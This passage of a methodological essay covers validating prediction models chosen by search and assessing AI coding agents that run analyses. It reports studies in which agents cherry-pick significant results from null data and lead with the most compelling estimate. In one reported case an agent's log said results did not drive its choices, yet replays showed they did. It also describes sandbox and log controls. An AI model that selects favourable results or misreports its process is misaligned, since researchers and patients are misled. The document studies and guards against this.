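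1. Before anyone explores the data, draw 15 responders and 15 non-responders at random and store their records where the analysts cannot open them.
2. Run the search on the other 70 patients.
3. Freeze the winning pipeline. This fixes the values used to fill gaps and scale the data, the chosen measurements, the fitted model, the random seed and the threshold for calling someone a likely responder.
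4. Write down which score will be the main result and what value would count as success.
5. Run the frozen pipeline on the 30 patients once.
6. Report the result, whatever it is.

Step 1 has to come before feature selection to prevent leakage. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of several hundred young people to predict attention problems. They found that selecting features using the whole sample raised the correlation between predicted and true values from 0.01 to 0.48.

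Step 3 is standard advice for omics tests, which use large numbers of molecular measurements. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) recommends that developers fully specify the computational procedure and lock it down through all later stages of development. Test developers at Duke University did not do this, because they left a random seed unfixed. Without a fixed seed, refitting a model can change a patient's prediction.

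A team can show that it fixed its predictions before seeing the held-out outcomes by hashing the prediction files first. *Transferability of Transcriptome-Based Gene-Dependency Models from Two-Dimensional Cancer Models to Patient-Derived Organoids* did this for 171 held-out models from a set of 852 laboratory cancer models, and evaluated the held-out outcomes once.

After step 6, a team may want to refit its pipeline on all 100 patients. The refitted model will probably be slightly better, but nobody has tested it, and the old threshold may no longer suit it. The protocol should state which version doctors will use.

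### What 30 patients can show

If the frozen model scores an AUC of 0.75 on 15 responders and 15 non-responders, Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of 0.09. The 95% interval runs from 0.57, barely better than guessing, to 0.93, which would be excellent.

| Held-out patients with and without the outcome | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 0.090 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
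| 50 and 50 | 0.049 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.034 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 250 and 250 | 0.022 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

Results at a threshold are even less certain. If the model correctly identifies 12 of the 15 responders, its sensitivity is 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 52% to 96%.

A useful model can also look useless on a small held-out set. With 15 patients in each group, an AUC must reach about 0.68 to be significantly better than guessing in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A model with a true AUC of 0.65 would score below that about 60% of the time.

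### Whether to split a small cohort

Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, argues that researchers should stop splitting data at random to validate prediction models. In one example, researchers studied 54 patients with leukaemia, building a model to predict relapse on 44 of them and testing it on the other ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model had placed exactly those three in its high-risk group.

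Steyerberg simulated 100,000 such tests, each with three relapses among ten patients. A model with a true AUC of 0.7 separated the two groups perfectly in 6% of the tests and scored worse than chance in 15%. A model with a true AUC of 0.9 separated them perfectly in 35%. Steyerberg calls validation with so few patients "merely window-dressing" and recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Even with that many patients, a model with a true AUC of 0.8 scored between 0.75 and 0.85 in 95% of simulations.

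For smaller cohorts, Steyerberg would build the model on all the patients and estimate its performance by cross-validation or the bootstrap. With 100 patients and an AUC of 0.75, the standard error is then at least 0.049, roughly half that from a held-out set of 30, and the final model is trained on 100 patients instead of 70. Steyerberg considers random splitting unnecessary in very large datasets because the optimism is negligible. There, measuring how performance varies between hospitals would be more informative.

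The case against splitting depends on the team being able to repeat every step of its analysis inside the cross-validation. Suppose an analyst tried four ways to group the patients' earlier treatments, kept the one with the best score and forgot the others. Nested cross-validation would then treat the chosen grouping as if it had been fixed from the start. A locked set would expose the resulting inflation on average, because none of its patients influenced the choice. It would not help if the analyst had used all 100 patients to choose a definition of response, because those would include the 30 in the locked set.

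Steyerberg's advice is therefore right for the arthritis protocol, where a program can rerun all 120 configurations in every fold. Splitting makes sense when a cohort is large enough to hold out at least 100 patients from each group. It can also be the better choice when people will make many decisions by hand and new patients will be hard to find, but a team that holds out only 30 patients should expect a very rough estimate of performance. If the team can recruit more patients later, it would do better to develop the model on all current patients and test it on the new ones.

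### Taking several finalists to the held-out set

A team that does not want to rely on a single model can freeze several finalists and score them all on the held-out patients, provided that it corrects for the number of models and reports every score.

With five finalists, a Bonferroni correction replaces each 95% interval with a 99% interval. For an AUC of 0.75 on 15 patients with the outcome and 15 without, the interval widens from 0.57–0.93 to 0.52–0.98. Choosing the best finalist on the held-out set also inflates its score again. If all five have a true AUC of 0.75 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be about 0.05 too high on average. Rink and Brannath's confidence bounds lose less precision when finalists make similar predictions, but they too need more than a few dozen patients.

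This correction works because the team chose all five models without using the held-out patients. A simpler option is to name one of the five as the main model in advance and treat the other four scores as exploratory. The main result then needs no correction.

### How repeated looks turn test patients into training patients

The Bonferroni correction is no longer enough when the team uses one held-out score to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem on simulated data with no signal in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a held-out set.

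Their imaginary analyst calculated each variable's correlation with the label in the training set and in the held-out set, and kept the variables whose correlations were large enough and had the same sign in both. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Checking one variable reveals only whether its chance correlation in the held-out set has the same sign as in the training set, but 500 such facts were enough to fit the classifier to the held-out records.

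The same thing can happen without any training data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on prediction contests in which a competitor submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each case. With 30 held-out patients and 100 sets of guesses, the majority vote would be right for about 25 of the patients but no better than a coin toss on new ones.

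An honest team does something similar, though less efficiently, when it tests a model on the held-out patients, changes it, tests it again and keeps whatever helped. After a few rounds, the team has used those patients' data to choose its model, so it can get a fair score only from new patients.

### Rationing what the held-out set reveals

Computer scientists have designed ways to reuse a held-out set by limiting what the analyst learns from it. Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

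1. The analyst submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, the analyst gets only the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
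4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In step 2, the analyst learns only that the training figure is about right. In step 3, the noise hides the influence of any single record. This idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. If no record can noticeably change the answers, the analyst cannot tailor a model to particular records. With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout kept the analyst from fitting the held-out set on the random data. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 variables weakly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier.

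However, each half of their data contained 10,000 records. With 30 held-out patients, a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 would score more than 0.04 above or below it over half the time by chance, so even models that don't overfit would soon exhaust the budget. A random forest that memorises its training patients would use up a unit on almost every query. The team could submit cross-validated accuracies instead of training accuracies, since the proof allows any starting estimate, but searching many pipelines inflates those too.

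The theorem's formal guarantee requires about a million held-out cases to answer ten queries within 0.1 of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and the method worked in their experiment with far fewer cases, but the theory does not support using it with 30.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for contest leaderboards, reveals less:

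1. The program scores a new submission on the held-out cases.
2. If its error is lower than the best reported so far by more than a set step, the program publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best error.

With a step of 0.1, the published error can improve only about ten times, however many models a competitor submits. There are therefore relatively few possible sequences of answers, and each sequence determines what a given competitor submits. This lets Blum and Hardt apply a correction much like Bonferroni's across all the models the competitor could submit. They also offer a version that sets the step automatically and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models.

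They tested this version with 4,000 held-out labels. The random-guess attack badly distorted scores on an ordinary leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the two leaderboards gave nearly the same ranking. A competitor with many accounts can weaken the protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed to maintain it grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams that share one clinical cohort and compare results could create the same problem.

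The Ladder's guarantee also fails in a small cohort. With ten submissions and a step of 0.1, keeping the published error within 0.2 of the best model's true error with 95% confidence requires about 3,800 cases. With 30 cases, the formula's upper bound on the probability of failure is above 1, so the guarantee is uninformative.

A stricter rule can work with few patients. A colleague keeps the 30 patients' outcomes and tells the analysts only whether each model passed, and the team agrees to stop at the first pass or after five attempts. Every answer before a pass is a fail, so the held-out patients cannot influence which models the analysts try. An ordinary Bonferroni correction for five tests is then enough, and it raises the AUC needed to pass from about 0.68 to 0.75. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also describes a method that returns only yes-or-no answers, for scientists who want to confirm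 hypotheses before publishing. A pass is evidence of signal, but the passing model's score is still too high on average.

### A model chosen on its validation set

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative Multi-Omics and Machine Learning Unveil Plakophilin 1 as a Robust Diagnostic*, openly reported using external data to choose a model. They trained 56 models on 23 samples to distinguish thymoma, a rare tumour of the thymus gland, from normal tissue. They then scored each model on samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and chose the one with the highest AUC, 0.983.

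Li and colleagues warn in their methods section that this score is not fully independent evidence because it determined the choice. But in the same section they write that they used the Atlas data only for the final assessment, and in the results they call the data an independent external validation set. A reader who missed the warning would mistake 0.983 for a fair external result.

The Atlas data contained 120 tumours but only two normal samples, so the AUC depends almost entirely on where the model ranked those two. If scores in both groups follow Gaussian distributions, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would reach 0.983 or more about one time in five, and Li and colleagues picked the best of 56 models. At the chosen threshold, the model classified one of the two normal samples correctly.

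Li and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.900 from nested cross-validation on the 23 training samples, with an interval from 0.730 to 1.000. This is closer to a fair estimate, but it accounts only for tuning the chosen model, not for choosing it from among 56. They had also narrowed the inputs to 26 genes beforehand, partly by comparing tumours with normal tissue in the same 23 samples, so some leakage remains. They rightly call for validation in another cohort.

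### Public cohorts that many teams have searched

Even if each team tries only one pipeline, a research field can collectively try many on the same cohort. Much of the work on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans uses a single public collection, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). By 2016, researchers had published hundreds of pipelines for the disease. Journals and authors favour pipelines that score well, so the published results resemble the best of a very large number of tries.

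Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, imitated this process with 264 pipelines. For each set-up, they drew two separate groups of ADNI participants 2,000 times, each time choosing the pipeline with the best cross-validated accuracy in one group and looking up its accuracy in the other.

In telling people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, most of the apparent gain from choosing among pipelines was real when there were more than 150 participants. In predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within two years, less than half of the apparent gain was real at any sample size Mendelson and colleagues tried. With 160 participants, the best and worst pipelines differed by about 16 percentage points in the group used for ranking and about 6 in the group not used for ranking.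 The search still found better pipelines on average, and they saw no sign that trying more pipelines made the chosen one worse.

When teams share a cohort, a chance result can also appear to replicate. If a method happens to suit the people in ADNI, other teams testing it on the same people will probably find that it works too. The CADDementia contest avoided this by scoring entries on hidden data. All 29 entries did worse than their creators had estimated, by almost 20 percentage points of accuracy on average. Differences between the contest's patients and those used for development may explain part of the gap. Other datasets in brain research are also heavily reused. In *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, Grootswagers and Robinson (2021) counted more than 35 papers that reused the recordings from two influential studies or the 92 images shown to participants in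 them.

The same problem affects statistical tests. Suppose one researcher tests two relationships in a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. After a Bonferroni correction, only the first is significant. If two researchers each test one of these relationships, neither applies a correction and both report a finding. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that neither the passing of time nor a change of researcher justifies treating the two cases differently.

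One study tested for links between 68 measures of brain thickness and 182 measures of behaviour in a well-known public dataset. Correcting for all 12,376 tests together left two significant links. Treating each behaviour as a separate study, corrected only for its own 68 tests, left 30 or 44 significant links, depending on the correction method. About 30 of these hypothetical studies could have reported a discovery, instead of two.

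Thompson and colleagues compare ways to tighten the threshold as more people use a dataset. Under "α-debt", the tenth test uses a tenth of the usual threshold. Under "α-spending", each test uses up half of what remains of a fixed total:

| Test | Threshold under α-debt | Threshold under α-spending |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Tenth | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

α-spending keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, but later researchers can detect almost nothing. α-debt is gentler, and the risk grows slowly. After ten tests, it could be as high as 15%. A third method, "α-investing", relaxes the threshold after a significant result and tightens it after the others, so it requires a complete record of results in order.

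All these methods need a count of earlier tests, and nobody knows how many went unpublished. A team building a prediction model on a public cohort has the same problem, because it can correct for its own search but not for other teams' searches. It can at least list earlier models from the same cohort and say which of its choices came from them. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* asks authors to declare any earlier or parallel studies of the same question in the same data. Thompson and colleagues suggest that data archives keep some records hidden and score models on request, though they warn that small hidden sets are easier to overfit.

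### What external validation adds

Thirty patients drawn at random from the arthritis cohort attended the same hospital as the other 70, so a score on them cannot show how the model would perform elsewhere. Testing the model at several outside hospitals is stronger than testing it at one, because a single hospital might happen to resemble the original hospital.

A model can score lower at another hospital for several reasons. If the arthritis model has a nested AUC of 0.70 but scores 0.62 at a second hospital, the drop could be due to chance if the second group is small. The laboratory may also measure C-reactive protein differently, or the patients may be more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Scoring the simple clinical model on the same patients helps separate these explanations. If both models' scores drop by about the same amount, the new patients are probably harder to predict.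 If only the arthritis model's score drops, the cause may be the search or measurements that only that model uses.

If half the patients respond at the first hospital but only 30% at the second, the model may rank patients equally well at both, and so have a similar AUC, but overestimate the chance of response for most patients at the second. The team should therefore compare predicted with observed response rates and check the frozen threshold as well as the AUC. If it adjusts the model or the threshold to suit the second hospital, it needs further patients to test the new version.

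The size of a held-out set matters as much as its distance from the development data. Steyerberg cites the 70-gene breast cancer signature, later sold as MammaPrint. Its first publication used 78 women for development and 19 for validation, and reported a relative risk of 18 for women with a poor signature. The relative risk fell to 5.1 in a study of 295 women and to 2.4 in a trial of 6,693, so the signature was still informative, but much less so than in the first 19 women.

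The arthritis team would probably do best to develop the model on all 100 patients, report the nested score and freeze the model. The team could then recruit 100 responders and 100 non-responders at other hospitals. An AUC of 0.70 in that group would have a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

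## When AI agents run the search

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, write and run programs, read the results and decide what to try next. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 statistical models per run and choose one to report. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, the arthritis team could run a hundred complete analyses of its cohort for less than $200.

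An agent also devises its analyses as it goes, partly in response to what it finds in the data, so nobody can list all the possible analyses in advance. Its final report may leave out most of what it tried. Human analysts often work this way too, but they would remember the first attempt if asked to start over. A team can clear an agent's workspace and run it again with the same instructions on different data to see what it would have done.

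### Significant findings in data without effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as employment and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The agents had to use a standard regression, but they could choose the outcome, the time point, the participants and the adjustment variables. In the prompt, they were invited to explore the data and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding".

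| Agent | Datasets with a significant main finding | Tests the agent said it had run (median) | Significant reports that opened with no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

The last two columns cover only the reports with a significant finding.

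Running many tests can produce these results without invented numbers or coding errors. Nine outcomes at two time points give 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets. Subgroups and adjustment variables add more chances. Claude Opus 5.5 reported running the most tests but produced the fewest false findings, so how an agent chooses its main result matters as well as how many tests it runs.

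Many agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing without being asked. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models did so for nearly all their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna for 58%. But they never returned the corrected p-value for the main finding, and no agent gave it in the opening lines of more than a quarter of its reports of significant findings.

These corrections are also unreliable because an agent counts only the tests it ran. In a later experiment on real data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests on different subsamples of one dataset. A valid Bonferroni correction would have to count every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently.

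### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how strongly an agent's choice depends on the result:

1. Run the agent on the full dataset. Keep its chosen analysis, the program that carries it out, and its p-value, u.
2. Draw many smaller samples from the dataset without replacement.
3. Run the saved program on each sample. Call the sample favourable if its p-value is u or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
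4. Start a fresh agent with the original prompt on samples of both kinds, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.
5. Calculate a, the share of favourable samples on which it does so, and b, the share of unfavourable ones.

If there is no real effect, a valid p-value falls at or below u with probability u. Among all the datasets on which the agent would report this analysis, the share with a p-value of u or lower is therefore

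corrected p = u × a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b).

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02 and chooses the same analysis on 30% of favourable samples but only 5% of unfavourable ones. If there were no effect, it would choose this analysis on 5.5% of all samples (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.055). The agent is thus 0.30/0.055, or about 5.5, times as likely to choose it when the sample is favourable as it is overall. Multiplying 0.02 by this ratio gives a corrected p-value of 0.11. If the agent chose the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable samples, the p-value would stay the same.

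The samples must look like ordinary datasets. Sampling with replacement would create duplicate participants, which an agent might notice. In early trials, agents spent time trying to explain why the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data, so the researchers changed the documentation for each replay.

In simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, with 640 replays per trial. The researchers also tested the correction on data from three published studies, after shuffling the real treatment or adding an imaginary one. On these data, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%, with 240 replays per dataset.

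The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the replay test found a significant result in 49%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. In 19 of the 99 usable trials without effects, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not calculate a corrected p-value and treated the finding as not significant.

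### What happened on real questions

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to two questions from economics and social science. In the first, GPT-6-Luna analysed data on 410 fast-food restaurants to test whether a higher minimum wage in New Jersey had affected employment. It reported that employment increased (p = 0.025). It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, and correcting for this difference raised the p-value to 0.043. The upper bound on the corrected p-value, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052, so the finding was no longer significant at the 5% level.

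The second question was whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. The agent compared six survey questions and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". It wrote in its log that the comparison was a check and that the results were not driving its decisions. Yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which was still significant.

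Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such preference on the minimum-wage data. It chose the same analysis in about 90% of replays of each kind, and in nearly all of them it did not lead with the most statistically compelling result. The same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task does not reliably predict good behaviour on another.

### Assumptions and cost

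The method requires the researcher to write the prompt without looking at the data. If the researcher reads the first result and asks for another attempt, the replays cannot reproduce that decision. The sampled units must be independent, so all of a patient's records have to stay together. The p-value must be one that would have been valid if the analysis had been chosen in advance. The agent must write correct code and describe its analysis accurately enough for a match to be recognisable.

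The estimate also assumes that the agent chooses the reported analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a request as vague as "find me something interesting". In addition, the agent's tendency to choose favourable results must be about as strong on the smaller samples as on the full data. If it isn't, extra replays will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the resulting error.

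That second assumption makes the method hard to use in a small cohort. The simulated trials had 2,000 participants, and the replays used 200 of them. A tenth of the arthritis cohort would be ten patients, and an agent would probably analyse them very differently from the full 100. The method also corrects only the p-value, so an inflated AUC would stay inflated. None of the tests involved a clinical prediction model, although one of the three published studies was a trial of a workplace health programme.

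At $1.68 a run, 640 replays would cost about $1,100, and the 3,000 used for the minimum-wage question would cost about $5,000. Actual prices depend on the model and the task.

### Beliefs and instructions

Several studies have tested whether a prompt can push an agent towards a particular answer. Miao and colleagues told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, but gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. On all four questions, the reported results differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs. On another of the questions, about immigration and welfare, a smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to break the link between the two.

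The two sides' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over ten rounds of modelling. The gap widened again when each agent picked its final analysis. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and most human reviewers agreed on 31 of the 40 they checked, so reviewers could not have detected the gap by looking for bad methods.

Newer models seem less responsive to an assigned belief. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found that 22 of 37 accepted analyses by the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were significant in the direction of the agent's belief, compared with none by Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. But GPT-6-Luna was the agent that reported a false finding in 98% of trials when asked for something compelling.

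Explicitly asking agents to find support for a hypothesis has a stronger effect. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets, using four language models. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. But the share of agents concluding that the data supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among those strongly encouraged to search for support than among those told that it was implausible. An AI auditor that could read the complete record of each run rejected 57% of analyses under the strongest encouragement and 23% under neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

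In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. This barely changed the estimates, but it greatly changed one agent's conclusions. For Claude Code, the share of models with a significant negative effect rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the range of chance, while the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, the number of such runs rose only from 3 to 5.

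The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the models that each agent fitted, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code under the neutral prompt. Choosing a different result to report does not change the average result across those models, just as the average AUC of 120 configurations is the same whichever one a team publishes. Miao and colleagues looked mainly at the single analysis that each agent reported, where selection has its full effect.

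With the neutral prompt, half of Claude Code's conclusions quoted a decision rule the agent had written in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the instruction to find support, only 2 of 20 did. The arthritis team should therefore put its success criterion in the prompt and have a separate program apply it.

The agents also had different amounts of freedom. Alizadeh and colleagues gave theirs one hypothesis to test, while the agents in the simulated employment trials could choose any outcome in any group of participants as their main result. An agent asked to "find the best predictor of anything in this cohort" would have at least as much freedom as those in the employment trials.

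### Safeguards in biomedical research

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other had to find no link. The first reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported a score 0.005 points higher for the same increase (p = 0.86).

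The results conflict less than they seem to from the p-values, because the second agent's 95% interval (−0.050 to 0.060) included the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise, and a reader could easily mistake that imprecision for evidence of no link.

Fa and Culjak propose that agents try to disprove their own claims by looking for other explanations and running checks that a false claim would probably fail. In the sepsis study described earlier, such an agent might have tested age and sex alone and found that they separated the two groups well. These checks can expose confounding and results that depend on fragile analysis choices, but they cannot reveal that a result is due to chance in which patients were sampled, because every reanalysis uses the same patients.

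Miao and colleagues' "m-value" has the same limitation. It compares a reported result with those from many other acceptable analyses of the same data, and is small when few of them are as extreme. The m-value for the immigration finding above was 0.23, so the result looked ordinary, even though the replays showed that the agent favoured it when it was significant. An inflated result will also look ordinary if a leak or a lucky sample affects every analysis.

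A randomised negative control tests whether an agent finds patterns in noise. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) included one in its evaluation of an open-source research agent on clinical data. The agent proposed hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and distinguished real signal from the randomised data. Data from an external cohort also supported its hypotheses.

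A single control is weak evidence. An agent that reports false findings in 54% of datasets without effects would still pass one control 46% of the time, but would pass five independent controls only 2% of the time. Passing every control shows only that the agent rarely finds patterns in noise. It doesn't measure how well a particular model predicts. The external cohort is a stronger test of a specific claim, provided the agent had no access to its data or published results.

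An instruction alone is not enough to prevent that access. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, runs the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the held-out file does not exist. A fixed program outside the sandbox then tests the finished model, so the agent cannot choose a more favorable test. In Sargsyan's trials, code inside the sandbox could not read the file even when given its exact location.

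The same design limits false discoveries with an error budget that works much like α-investing. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1% of reported discoveries were false, compared with 41% when every test used the 5% threshold. But each hypothesis needs its own held-out patients, and a cohort of 100 has too few.

A sandbox also cannot remove what a model learned in training. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original minimum-wage study in 19% of its replays. A hospital's unpublished records are therefore safer for this kind of test than a well-known public cohort.

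### A workable arrangement for one cohort

Nested cross-validation can repeat an agent's choices, unlike a human analyst's, if a fresh agent does the work in every fold. For the arthritis cohort, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone explores the data, fix the prompt, the definition of response, the exclusions, the metric and a time limit for each run.
2. Have a separate program divide the patients into ten groups. Give a fresh agent the records of 90 patients in a sandbox without internet access, and keep the other ten outside it.
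3. Require the agent to return a finished model. The separate program applies it to the ten hidden patients and does not show the agent the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh agent for each of the other groups. The AUC from all 100 predictions is the main result.
5. Run another fresh agent on all 100 patients to produce the model for the clinic, and record its cross-validated AUC.
6. Shuffle the outcomes, run a fresh agent on all 100 patients, and record its AUC in the same way. Do this 99 times and compare the results with the AUC from step 5.

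This arrangement takes 110 runs. At the price and speed that Miao and colleagues report, the runs would cost about $185 and take 28 hours if done one after another. Researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly outside medicine, so a team should try it on simulated patients first.

Hiding patients from the agent in steps 2 to 4 guards against scores inflated by chance during the search or by leakage in the agent's code. As with any nested score, the main result measures how well the search procedure performs, which here means this agent with this prompt.

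The shuffled runs test for signal and, unlike the replay method, use the whole cohort. They are a fair comparison only if the agents cannot tell real data from shuffled data by other means, such as file names, notes from earlier runs or summary tables in the documentation. To check the sandbox itself for leaks, the team can put ten of the shuffled datasets through steps 2 to 4, which takes 100 more runs. The AUCs on hidden patients should average about 0.5. A clearly higher average would mean that the agents had some access to the hidden outcomes.

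The separate program should write the run log where the agent cannot edit it. The log should include every command as well as every trained model, because a plot or a quick regression can influence what the agent tries next. It will show which analyses the agent dropped. The reruns are also needed because the log cannot show what the agent would have tried with different patients.

A team can still undo these protections by rewriting the prompt after a disappointing AUC and starting again. This brings back the bias that nesting removes, so the team should report the result of every prompt it tried and test the final model on new patients.

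## Judging a published model that came out of a search

Readers of a published paper rarely have the team's log, so they must reconstruct the search from the methods section, the supplement and any shared code. Six questions, taken in order, cover most of what they need:

1. How many configurations did the team try? Multiply the options in the methods section: ways to fill gaps, feature selectors, classifiers, settings. If a program chose the settings, look for its number of trials or its time limit. Then add choices made outside the program, such as a second definition of the outcome. If the paper describes only the winner, treat the count as unknown.
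2. Which patients' outcomes did the team use to choose the winner? Find the sentence that calls a model "best" or "optimal" and check which scores it refers to.
3. Which patients produced the headline score? If they also helped to choose the winner, the score is probably too high, even if the paper calls them an external validation set, as the thymoma study did.
4. Did the validation repeat the whole search? The words "nested cross-validation" are not enough, because some teams nest only the tuning and choose the features or the classifier beforehand.
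5. How many patients had the outcome, and how many did not? Count only the patients behind the headline score. If 30 of 1,000 patients relapsed, the AUC is about as noisy as in a cohort of 120 split evenly.
6. Does the paper show all the results? A winner that leads 500 similar configurations by 0.001 is a different finding from one that leads them by 0.1.

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* gives good answers to the second and third questions. The researchers compared six algorithms for predicting which thyroid cancers would resist radioactive iodine. They chose a random forest using only cross-validated results from the training patients, locked it, and then scored it on an external cohort. Its AUC was 0.944 in cross-validation and 0.892 in the external cohort. Logistic regression reached 0.879 in the external cohort, so readers can see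 that the more complex model gained little.

### A worked audit

Suppose a paper reports a model that predicts relapse in 80 patients, 40 of whom relapsed. The team tried 5,000 configurations with five-fold cross-validation, and the best had an AUC of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.88. The paper gives no other scores and no results from other patients.

The first and fifth answers are clear. The search covered 5,000 configurations, and each group had 40 patients. The same 80 patients were used to choose the winning configuration and to score it, the search was not repeated, and the results for the other 4,999 configurations are missing.

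With 40 patients in each group, the AUC of a useless model has a standard error of 0.065. The largest of 5,000 standard normal draws averages 3.68. By the earlier formula, noise alone would give an average best AUC of 0.74 if the scores were independent, and 0.61 if they had a correlation of 0.8.

Both figures are below 0.78, but this doesn't prove there is signal, because the formula leaves out the extra variation from retraining models in cross-validation. Under the same assumptions, noise alone would reach 0.78 in about 4% of cohorts if the scores were independent and in about 0.2% if their correlation were 0.8. If retraining raised the standard error from 0.065 to 0.08, those shares would rise to about 70% and about 2%, respectively.

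The model's true performance is even less certain. If all 5,000 configurations were equally good, subtracting the expected gain from luck would leave a true AUC of about 0.54 with independent scores and 0.67 with scores correlated at 0.8. If one configuration were far better than the others, most of the 0.78 could be real. The printed interval doesn't reduce this uncertainty because it doesn't account for the search.

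So a reader cannot judge this model without a nested or permuted search. A reviewer could reasonably request:

- **A nested AUC.** With ten outer folds, the team would need 250,010 fits, which would take about an hour and a half at JADBio's 48 models a second.
- **A permutation test of the whole search.** Each shuffle would take about nine minutes, so 99 would take about 14 hours.
- **The saved predictions and outcomes.** The table would hold 400,000 predictions, or 1.6 MB. With it, the reviewer could measure the correlations and run the bootstrap correction independently.
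- **All 5,000 scores, and a list of analyses run outside the program.**

If the team replied with a nested AUC of 0.66 and a permutation p-value of 0.01, the paper would have fairly good evidence of a modest signal. The AUC would still have a standard error of at least 0.06, so its 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.78. This evidence would justify a study in new patients, but not clinical use. If the team could supply none of these things, the reviewer could ask it to present the model as exploratory and remove the 0.78 from the abstract.

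### Choosing the winner on the validation cohorts

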